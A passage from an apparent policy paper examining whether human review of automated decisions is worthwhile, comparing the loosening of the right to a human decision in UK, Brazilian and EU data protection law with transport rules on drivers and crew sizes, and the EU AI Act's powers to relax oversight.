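Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose software sets the dose for 100,000 prescriptions a year and gets 1,000 wrong. A pharmacist reviews every prescription, catches 300 of the wrong doses and mistakenly changes 495 of the right ones.

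| | Wrong doses per year |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,000 |
| Corrected by the pharmacist | −300 |
| Introduced by the pharmacist | +495 |
| Software with the pharmacist | 1,195 |

In an ordinary year the review does harm, even though the pharmacist leaves 99.5% of the correct doses alone. The review would do more harm if the software were more accurate. If the software got only 0.1% of doses wrong, the pharmacist would correct 30 errors and still introduce about 500.

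Now suppose that once in ten years a faulty update would cause 10,000 wrong doses unless somebody stopped it immediately. Over that decade the review adds 1,950 ordinary mistakes. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the review is worth having as long as the pharmacist has at least a 19.5% chance of stopping the faulty update. A short trial would almost certainly end before such an update occurred and would conclude that the hospital should drop the review. (How long a trial must be to detect rare failures is a separate problem, which any law that relaxed oversight on evidence would have to solve.)

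The published experiments are also unlikely to reveal rare faults. The radiologists in the mammogram study made 1,350 ratings in total, far too few to expect to see a fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases. Researchers can plant errors, as that study did, but only the kinds they have thought of. So the evidence that oversight makes average results worse doesn't settle whether it is worthwhile as protection against rare faults. Oversight may fail to catch those too, because a pharmacist who has watched the software get things right for nine years may assume that the faulty update is right as well.

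A hospital could keep most of the protection against a faulty update, and avoid the 495 mistakes a year, by having a supervisor watch the daily totals without changing individual prescriptions. If doses suddenly doubled, the supervisor might notice and could switch the software off. For disasters of this kind, a person who monitors the system and can stop it, which is roughly what Article 14 requires, looks better than a person who must approve every decision.

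Totals don't help when a single act causes the disaster. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a human operator sat inside to supervise it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* says that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which left even an attentive person time to do very little. Preventing harm that quick calls for prior approval or limits set in advance.

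## Data protection law: where the right to a human decision was loosened

Research showing that human reviewers miss errors could give a legislature a reason to require less human review. Data protection law is a good place to look for that effect because three jurisdictions have tried to loosen the right to a human decision. Brazil removed human review from its data protection law in 2019, before most of that law took effect. The United Kingdom replaced Article 22 of the GDPR in 2025. The EU is still negotiating changes to its own version of that article.

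### The United Kingdom: from prohibition to permission

The UK kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU. In June 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs, whom Prime Minister Boris Johnson had asked for ways to cut regulation, recommended deleting it. They argued that the article made it costly to automate routine work, because companies had to keep a separate manual process for people who refused an automated decision. They also suggested that it prevented the use of some software that performed better than people.

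The government put the idea to a public consultation that September. Its paper suggested that companies might in future find it impracticable or disproportionate to keep staff available to review decisions. Most people who responded on this point opposed deletion. In June 2022 ministers dropped the idea and decided to keep the right to human review but end the general prohibition.

Putting this into law took three bills. Conservative ministers introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022, then withdrew it the following March in favour of a revised version. They said the revised bill as a whole would save £4.7 billion over ten years. It passed the House of Commons but lapsed in the House of Lords when Rishi Sunak called an election in May 2024. Labour won the election and that October introduced its own bill, which took much the same approach to automated decisions.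 The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

The reform therefore survived a change of government, which suggests that both main parties supported it. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group opposed it throughout, but the fiercest dispute in the final months of the last bill was about AI companies' use of copyrighted works.

Section 80 of the Act replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Previously, a company could let software make a significant decision alone only under one of three exceptions (contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent). Now it may do so unless a specific restriction applies. It must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

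In the EU, the supermarket chain that wants its hiring tool to reject 8,000 applicants must find an exception, and each is doubtful. It would struggle to argue that automatic rejection is necessary for a contract if its recruiters could read the applications, and consent may not be valid if applicants fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. In the UK, the chain can reject all 8,000 automatically if it provides the safeguards. If 2% of the applicants ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the recruiters spend about 27 hours on 160 reviews, instead of more than 1,300 hours on 8,000 applications.

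That saving is the main attraction of the reform for employers. The applicants who lose out are those who have a good case but do not ask for human review, perhaps because they assume a person has already considered them. The duty to tell people about the decision should reduce their number, but not by much if few applicants read the notice.

### What the UK still restricts

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. Software may use such data to make a significant decision alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the use of the data serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

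The Act also introduces a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, for which organisations can use personal data without weighing their interests against the person's. An organisation that relies on one of these interests must not leave a significant decision to software alone.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The test puts into statute roughly what EU regulators had already said, that a decision is still solely automated if a clerk merely rubber-stamps a score.

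Under the old article, however, a company that could show meaningful involvement was exempt from a prohibition, while under the new law it is exempt from the safeguards. If a clerk at a UK bank really considers each application, refused applicants have no right under these articles to have another person review the decision.

The secretary of state may make regulations declaring that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and that particular decisions do or do not have "similarly significant" effects. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. A minister could therefore declare that a clerk's brief check of a credit score is enough, which would remove those decisions from the safeguards. A minister could also use the power to tighten the rule if studies showed that such checks achieve nothing, but the Act does not require evidence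 for either change.

Much therefore depends on the regulator's guidance. Under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office advised that reviewers must actively weigh a system's recommendation and have the authority to go against it. In 2021 the office resisted deleting Article 22, but it viewed the later bills more favourably. While Parliament was debating the last of them, ministers promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts would have to take into account where relevant.

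### The EU accepted the British change

The UK had a strong reason not to loosen its rules too far, because many companies rely on the European Commission's finding that British data protection is adequate. The Commission had set its 2021 finding to expire in June 2025, then extended it by six months to examine the new Act.

In October 2025 the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to monitor the British government's new powers to change data protection rules by regulation, including the rules on automated decisions. In December the Commission renewed its finding that the UK adequately protects personal data, and that finding now runs until December 2031.

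This suggests that the EU has less influence over copies of the GDPR than it might seem. A country can drop the general prohibition in Article 22 and remain adequate, at least if it keeps human intervention on request. Even this may not be essential, since in September 2025 the Commission proposed to find Brazilian law adequate too, six years after Brazil stopped guaranteeing human review of automated decisions.

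### Brazil: a review without a reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, which President Michel Temer signed in August 2018, drew heavily on the GDPR but was weaker on automated decisions from the start because it did not prohibit them. Article 20 gave people a right to request review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affected their interests, including decisions about their credit or personality.

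Temer removed those words in December 2018, a few days before leaving office. He used a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure also created the national data protection authority, which gave Congress a reason to approve it.

Congress approved the measure in 2019 but restored human review in a more flexible form. A person would have to carry out the review, and the new authority would write rules for it that took account of the organisation's size and nature and how much data it handled.

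President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph when he signed the rest of the law in July 2019. He argued in his veto message that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. He also predicted that it would harm credit-risk analysis and the supply of credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

The argument about startups was weak because Congress had told the authority to consider a company's size. The authority could have exempted small firms or let them review only the most serious decisions. The argument about credit was stronger, since a bank that must pay people to review refusals may pass on the cost to borrowers. But reviewing refusals on request costs much less than reviewing every application, and the message contained no estimate of how many people would ask.

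Overriding a veto in Brazil takes an absolute majority in both chambers. Most deputies voted to override this one, but the Senate fell just short of the 41 votes needed. The right to human review was removed before the law's main provisions took effect in September 2020, so no one in Brazil ever used it or learned what it would have cost.

Brazilians can still request a review and ask for the criteria behind a decision, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds the criteria on that ground, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. But if a bank's software refuses a loan because it has confused the applicant with someone else of the same name, the bank may answer a request for review by running the application through the same software, which is likely to make the same mistake. The law doesn't require the bank to use a clerk or a better program, either of which might catch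 the error.

The AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would partly restore what Bolsonaro vetoed. It would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the art. A regulator or court could cite the state of the art to require less human review as systems improve, but could equally cite it to require more. The bill is still pending in the Chamber of Deputies. The new right would be narrower than the one in the 2018 law, which applied regardless of a system's risk.

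### The European Union: a prohibition restored in the drafts

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 into a list of permitted cases and widen the contract exception. The member states' negotiators seemed at first to reject both changes. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) was dated 20 February, ten days after the EU's data protection authorities adopted their joint opinion. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and in *The Digital Omnibus* it credited policymakers with listening to civil society, academics and the data protection authorities.

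The change returned in a milder form within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April explaining the next draft, says the new text on Article 22 responds to demands from several member states. It says the text preserves both a prohibition with limited exemptions and a right of the individual. The regulators had asked to keep the prohibition, and the new text largely does so.

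The Council's draft of 21 May rearranges the article but changes little of its substance. It restores "the right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions and moves the three exceptions into the same paragraph. The safeguards and the restrictions on sensitive data remain.

The main loosening is in recital 38 of the June draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which explains that a company may automate a decision for a contract even if a person could also make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one.

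The CJEU has relied on a recital to interpret Article 22 before. If it did so again, a bank could not lose the contract exception merely because it still employs loan officers. The bank would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract and offer human intervention afterwards. For contracts, the EU would be much closer to the British position, although Article 22 would still be worded as a prohibition.

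The wording about intrusiveness also limits the evidence a company needs. The regulators wanted companies to show that no equally effective and less intrusive method existed. A human decision could be such a method, so a company might have had to show that its software did better than its staff. Under Recital 38, companies compare automated methods only with one another. A lender could satisfy it by choosing the less intrusive of two scoring systems, even if its loan officers made fewer mistakes than either.

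### The October position and what comes next

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. They had been close to agreement for some time; the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate for negotiations, is dated 21 June.

Press coverage of the October text has focused on subjects other than automated decisions. White describes its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and cyber incidents, and reports no new approach to automated decisions. The text therefore probably keeps the approach of the May and June drafts: a right not to be subject to automated decisions, the same three exceptions, and a recital that makes the contract exception easier to use.

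The European Parliament has yet to settle its position and may want to go further. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, which opposes weaker privacy rules, has scored the amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the whole package. It counts 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as reducing privacy and 24 as strengthening it. For the Greens, the figures are 8 and 25. These totals do not show how many amendments concern Article 22 or what they would do to it, but they suggest that the Parliament is divided and that privacy groups cannot count on it to stop the loosening.

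Talks between the institutions must wait for the Parliament's position, due in February 2027. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

The official reasons for the package are mainly economic. The recitals in the May draft mention the EU's "competitiveness challenge" and the aim to "cut administrative compliance costs", as well as legal clarity. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister of state for European affairs, said after the October agreement that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

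The expected savings are modest. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* cites a Commission estimate of under €12 billion a year in administrative savings from all its simplification packages, not just the digital one. That is about 0.07% of the EU's GDP, and the change to Article 22 can account for only a small part of it.

Critics also say the Commission did too little preparatory work. In *AI* (2026), noyb criticizes the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. Germany, which voted against the October position, had wanted an impact assessment of the proposed cookie rules, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A fundamental rights assessment might have examined how often automated decisions go wrong and whom the errors affect.

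### Cost or evidence

| | United Kingdom | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | Conservative and Labour governments | Presidents Temer and Bolsonaro | The Commission, several member states and business federations |
| Who resisted | Most consultation respondents; rights groups | Congress, which restored human review | Data protection authorities and rights groups |
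| Main reasons given | Cost of manual processes; economic growth | Startups' business models; supply of credit | Legal certainty; compliance costs; competitiveness |
| General prohibition | Gone, except for sensitive data and one legal basis | Never existed | Kept in the Council's drafts |
| Human review on request | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Status | In force since February 2026 | In force since September 2020 | Under negotiation |

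The record mostly supports the hypothesis that loosening came from concern about cost and competitiveness. Of the three, the British taskforce came closest to an argument based on performance when it mentioned software that outperforms people, but this was a general claim, not a finding about particular systems. Legal uncertainty also mattered, particularly in the EU, where companies complained that regulators interpreted "necessary" differently. Uncertainty is partly a matter of cost, but a government could reasonably want a clearer rule even if it saved no money.

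Official reasons don't always reveal motives. Ministers who privately believed that software decides better than clerks might still talk about growth, because growth is easier to defend in public than a machine's judgment. The scope of the reforms is better evidence. A legislature that was responding to how well software performs would probably have started with the decisions it makes well, such as spotting duplicate insurance claims, and left the rest alone. But the British reform covers all significant decisions that do not involve sensitive data or the new legal basis, Brazil removed human review for every kind of decision, and the EU's recital would apply to any contract.

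The old rules don't fully explain the lack of evidence either. A strict requirement for human decisions can stop companies from learning how software performs on its own, but Article 22 has always had exceptions. Lenders that relied on them have lawfully made automated decisions since 2018, and could have published their error rates and the results of appeals. Governments could have asked for those figures before changing the law.

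Concern about cost does give companies some reason to care about accuracy. A bank loses money on bad loans, so it will probably test whether its software approves them before dismissing its loan officers. It has much less reason to check whether the software rejects creditworthy applicants, because it loses only the profit on each loan and may never learn that they would have repaid. Human review is mainly supposed to help those applicants.

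The defenders did not rely much on performance data either. British respondents valued human review as a safeguard, and the EU's regulators argued mainly about the structure of the article and the meaning of "necessary". The reformers could have cited studies, available by 2021, showing that human reviewers often miss errors, and the defenders could have cited studies of biased software.

A company's freedom to automate therefore does not depend on how well its software works. Under the British rules, a lender with an untested model has the same permission as one with ten years of audited results, and both must offer a refused applicant the same review.

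## Rules that required a driver or a third crew member

The governments that loosened the right to a human decision hardly mentioned how well the software performed. Transport is a better test of whether safety evidence can end a rule requiring a person, because crashes are easy to count and several such rules have already ended.

### The man who walked ahead

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required steam engines on the roads to have a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag, according to the encyclopedia entry *Locomotive Acts*. It also limited the engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England and cut the distance to 20 yards, though the walker still had to help horses past the engine. In 1896 the responsible minister, Henry Chaplin, mistakenly told MPs that the walker had to wave a red flag,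 according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

Parliament had written the rule for heavy engines that pulled loads. But the courts applied it to any vehicle not powered by a horse or a person's legs, so even a motorised tricycle needed three attendants.

The first government bill to exempt light vehicles came in June 1895. Its sponsor, George Shaw Lefevre, pointed to the motor carriages in use in Paris, one of which had averaged 15 miles an hour on a run to Bordeaux. According to Hansard, he told MPs that they were fully under control and frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did. The government fell within days, but its successor took up the idea. That August an MP described how a car belonging to Evelyn Ellis had travelled the 56 miles from Micheldever to Datchet in five and a half hours. Its average speed was about two and a half times the legal limit.

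Ministers' main arguments were about trade. Chaplin complained that foreigners held the main patents, and predicted an enormous new industry and cheaper transport for farmers. Opponents worried about damage to country roads, horse breeding and the livelihoods of London's cabmen. One MP wanted a second person in charge of the heaviest vehicles. The safety evidence was little more than what politicians had seen or heard of in France. According to Hansard, Lord Harris, who presented the bill to the House of Lords, admitted that officials had drafted it "in the dark" because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. He hoped the bill would let manufacturers gain that experience.

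Parliament therefore relaxed the rule to gather evidence it did not yet have, and did so cautiously. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* treated vehicles as carriages only if they weighed less than three tons. Parliament also set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which officials could lower by regulation, as Hansard shows. Heavier engines, which the rule was originally meant for, kept their attendants after the motor car arrived. Under an 1898 act quoted in Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars*, they needed two people to drive or attend to them and, except for steamrollers, a third to help with horses.

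The British rule had kept British manufacturers from showing what a light car could do, so evidence from France mattered. A country with a strict mandate can sometimes use evidence from a country without one, if conditions in the two are similar enough.

### The third seat in the cockpit

In 1948 the US Civil Aeronautics Board began requiring a flight engineer on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). Unions had asked for a third crew member after a series of accidents. According to *Flying the Line Vol. 2*, a history of the pilots' union, Lockheed supported them because its Constellation already needed three people and a rival that needed only two would have been cheaper to run.

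The aviation regulator, the FAA, dropped the weight rule in 1965, long before the presidential task force that usually gets the credit. It replaced the rule with a workload test, which required a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely given each member's tasks. The FAA approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. Larger jets such as the 747 still flew with a crew of three.

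The smaller jets then kept a third crew member mainly because of union policy and contracts. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted three people in every new jet, and United Airlines flew its 737s that way. *Flying the Line* concedes that the third person had nothing to do and that the union struggled to get managers to provide "meaningful duties". Pilots at Wien Air Alaska went on strike for 653 days, partly over the third crew member, and returned to a two-person cockpit. Delta's pilots had accepted two-person crews from the start. When a colleague polled 75 of them after a year on the DC-9, only two pilots wanted a third crew member.

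In August 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA threatened a national stoppage. An agreement to appoint a task force averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan named a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general to the task force and gave them 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and reviewed each side's studies.

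### What the task force counted

The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found that both sides had drawn conclusions the data could not support. Boeing had claimed that two-person crews were safer, but crew size had no evident connection to most of the accidents it counted. ALPA had included turboprops in its two-person group, which made two-person crews look worse.

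The task force then made its own comparison, using all 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
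| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look far safer in the first row, but most of that gap came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on 747s. Three-person crews look safer in the last row because their aircraft flew longer routes, with fewer takeoffs and landings per hour. The task force preferred to count by departure, since most accidents happen near airports. It concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable, and gave weight to the 19 million departures that two-person jets had made over more than 14 years.

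That conclusion rests on few accidents. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. The true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews, so the figures ruled out a large increase in risk but not a moderate one.

Some of the other evidence favoured a third person. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews reported near-collisions that they had time to avoid, the third person was the first to see the other aircraft 37% of the time. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and few stated the size of the crew. It also looked at cockpit design, workload and air traffic control before concluding that a third person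 in the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought two people could also safely fly the forthcoming Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310, subject to certification.

The burden of proof therefore mattered as much as the data. Two-person jets were already flying, so the task force asked whether safety justified adding a third crew member. If it had required proof that removing the third member did not make flying less safe, data from 23 accidents would not have been enough.

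### How the union took it

ALPA had told the task force that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary, so its public position could change with the evidence. But *Flying the Line* calls the outcome a foregone conclusion, and Tom Ashwood, a senior union officer at the time, called it a "set-up" between the union's president, J.J. O'Donnell, and the transportation secretary. O'Donnell lost standing among the members, but the ruling ended a quarrel that had divided the union for years. The third seat disappeared as airlines replaced their older aircraft.

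In its *Single Pilot Operations Series*, ALPA now says that it agreed to two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. This account leaves out the threatened stoppage, but it suits the union's present campaign because it implies that anyone who wants to remove another pilot should have to meet the same standard.

The union gave way partly because the task force's figures provided a respectable reason to stop fighting. Its members were also divided, some airlines had already stopped using a third crew member, and no manufacturer still needed one to protect its sales.

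### One pilot awake

EU rules now require two pilots on all commercial jets, and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. European regulators have recently considered letting one pilot fly the aircraft during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) says that Airbus and Dassault proposed this to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Flights with a single pilot from start to finish might follow later.

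EASA commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, who reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed people and ran two sets of simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout the cruise.

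One difficulty was that a sleeping pilot can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. According to the study, the pilot would probably not obey a rule against making decisions for a fixed time after waking if there were an emergency. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilot would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

Another problem was noticing that the pilot at the controls had fallen ill. One simulation suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and the researchers found no device that could detect illness as reliably. A colleague also catches ordinary mistakes. In one experiment, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only when the resting pilot returned. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours and the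 trial periods lasted two and a half hours.

The study did not find that such flights would cause more accidents. The researchers could not judge some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot because manufacturers had not shared the details. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and said further work was needed before it explored the idea again. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes the decision as a pause.

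EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpits" that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove them on flights with two pilots. Such flights would be a good test of an illness detector, because engineers could compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed, but a poorer test of how one person copes alone. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) says the pressure to remove a pilot has not ended.

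The two inquiries reached different results partly because they started from different positions. The American task force had years of flights with the smaller crew to examine, thanks to the FAA's 1965 decision. EASA had simulators, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a crew member. Placing the burden there is reasonable when the first real trial would carry passengers, but it also makes the evidence much harder to obtain.

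### A treaty that says every vehicle needs a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It was written with cars, carts and herds of animals in mind. Governments have since loosened the requirement twice without deleting it.

An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed systems that help to drive a car if they met international technical rules or if the driver could override them or switch them off. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national laws on its operation. This exception applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so being legal in Germany does not entitle a driverless car to operate in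 France.

Article 34 bis lets each country decide what safety requirements a system must meet, rather than setting a common threshold. This made agreement easier because cautious governments didn't have to loosen their own rules. The convention's procedure also helped, since it treats governments that do nothing as consenting. An amendment passes unless at least a third of the member countries object within a year.

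### California's permits

The United States never joined the 1968 convention, and its states largely decide who may operate a driverless car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering vehicles to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

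The rules for testing without a driver took effect in April 2018. A company must certify that it has tested its cars in controlled conditions similar to those they will encounter on the road, keep a communication link with a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, received the first such permit that October. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

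California can also reverse these steps. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. About three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but not Waymo's, saying that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The permits did not require a company to prove that its cars crashed less often than human drivers do. As with the two-person jets, the large safety comparisons came after regulators relaxed the rules, and would not have been possible otherwise.

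### The crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with human rates based on police reports and the miles people drive. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

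Waymo has since published figures for a much longer distance, more than 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, according to EVwire's *Waymo safety update*. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than expected of human drivers. That is 45 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of about 48. For crashes that caused any injury, the reduction was 82%.

The rate of serious crashes among human drivers differs greatly between cities. Waymo estimates it at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, and at 0.02 and 0.01 for its own cars in those cities. Comparing its cars with a national average for human drivers could therefore be misleading, and Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive.

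A gap this large is hard to explain by bias in the benchmark, though a company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. The figures are less informative about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 220 million miles are too few for a firm comparison. The results describe Waymo's whole service, including remote staff who advise cars that get stuck. They do not show that another company's cars would do as well, or that a driverless truck would be safe on a motorway.

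### Bills to put a person back

Union-backed bills in California have mainly targeted trucks. In 2023 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 316 by large majorities, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. The bill would have required a trained person in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and a similar bill a year later.

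The 2023 bill directed the Department of Motor Vehicles to report, after some years of testing, on the trucks' safety and their effect on jobs, and to recommend whether to keep the requirement. The inclusion of jobs shows that the legislature was concerned about employment as well as safety. Even a perfectly safe truck could put its driver out of work, so a low crash rate would not resolve that concern.

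Newsom mainly argued that the department already had the power to regulate the trucks. He did not claim that they had been shown to be safe, and California did not yet let companies test such heavy vehicles without a driver. The vetoes left that expert agency free to require a driver for as long as it saw fit. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor could decide differently.

The dispute has also reached passenger cars. In 2025, Boston city councillors considered a proposal, again supported by the Teamsters, to require a person on board driverless vehicles. By then Waymo's safety record was public. Boston has snow and an old street plan, so councillors could reasonably doubt that results from Phoenix would carry over, but a rule that always required a person on board would have prevented Waymo from testing whether they did.

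### What benefits offices and armies lack

Evidence did most to settle the argument over the third crew member, and it is now the best argument for driverless taxis. In both cases, everyone agreed that a crash was a bad outcome, and investigators or the police recorded the serious ones. People had done the same job for years, which gave a baseline for comparison. An expert agency could also set conditions and allow the new arrangement on a limited scale before the figures were conclusive. The proposal for one pilot in the cruise has not had such a limited trial. Parliament had almost none of this in 1896 and acted mainly in the hope of a new industry.

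The transport rules also rested on narrower reasons. The 1981 task force heard arguments about accidents, workload and distraction, with jobs as a background concern. Nobody seems to have claimed that passengers had a right to a third crew member, whereas many defenders of Article 22 of the GDPR rely on a right to a hearing.

Outcomes are harder to count for welfare decisions. A wrongly refused claimant may never appeal, and two experienced officials may disagree about who qualifies. An agency could still create a baseline by having a panel decide a random sample of claims again, without knowing whether an official or software made the original decision. It could also run a staged trial more safely than an airline, since it can pay arrears to people it wrongly refused. But few countries have a body that licenses benefits software as the FAA licenses aircraft. Data protection authorities can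 judge whether a decision was lawful, but certifying error rates is not their main job. Most of these gaps therefore exist because nobody has set up the necessary tests and institutions.

Weapons are a harder case because armies often dispute who was a civilian, and nobody has a reliable error rate for soldiers in comparable fighting. The Pentagon does have expert reviewers and test ranges, and the supervised ship defences that it exempts from senior review could serve as an early stage of a trial. But an enemy changes tactics in response to a weapon, unlike pedestrians, who do not try to defeat a taxi's sensors, so a good record in one war might be a poor guide to the next. Much of the record would also be secret, so outsiders could not check it as the task force checked Boeing's figures.

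Airlines also have different incentives from benefits agencies and armies. McLucas and colleagues pointed out that airline executives and their families fly in the same aircraft as everyone else, and that accidents drive passengers away. A benefits agency saves money when its software wrongly refuses a claim, and an army that hits the wrong house may never learn who was inside. In both cases, someone other than the agency or army using the system would have to count the mistakes.

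## How the law could relax oversight on evidence

Regulators could act on crash records because the law let them approve one aircraft or one taxi company at a time. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a weaker power. The Commission can change which systems count as high-risk, and therefore which ones people must be able to oversee under Article 14. With one exception for regulated products, it can't reduce the oversight required for a system because it has performed well. The GDPR is more flexible because it lets national parliaments authorise automated decisions.

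### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

Suppose trials proved that software marks exams more accurately and fairly than teachers do. Annex III of the Act lists exam marking as a sensitive use, so the software would normally count as high-risk. The Commission could exempt it from Article 14 in two ways, both through delegated acts.

Under Article 6(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may add to or modify the four conditions that exempt a listed system from the high-risk category. To do so, it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It could arguably add a condition based on performance, such as passing an independent test. But it may not change the rule that any system that profiles people is high-risk, so a new condition would not exempt hiring tools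 or credit scores.

Under Article 7(3), the Commission may instead remove systems from the list if they no longer pose significant risks and if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. This is a crude way to relax oversight because it would also lift the duties on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. Since the list describes uses and not products, removal would probably exempt poor exam software as well as good.

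One criterion for judging risk is whether a person can override the system, which could make the reasoning circular. If exam software has done little harm because teachers kept correcting it, the Commission might take its good record as a reason to remove it from the list, and schools would then no longer have to let teachers correct it. The Commission would need to know how the software performs without correction, but there tends to be little evidence of this while the law requires oversight.

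Article 6(7) requires the Commission to tighten the rules by deleting one of the four conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection. Article 6(6) allows the Commission to loosen the rules by adding a condition, but does not require it to. For the list of uses, additions and removals are both optional. Under Article 6(8), no change to the conditions may reduce the overall level of protection. Read strictly, that could block almost any relaxation, but a more sensible reading would let the Commission drop duties that no longer protect anyone.

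The exception for regulated products dates from July 2026. The European Parliament and Council required the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Article 14 and neighbouring duties for products such as medical devices on the grounds that their own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission will compare the laws rather than the performance of machines and people, so excellent trial results won't help a manufacturer if its sector's law has no equivalent requirement.

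Delegated acts are much easier to pass than amendments. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. Under the EU treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. So the 13 governments that could block an ordinary amendment could not stop a delegated act by themselves. But either institution can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.

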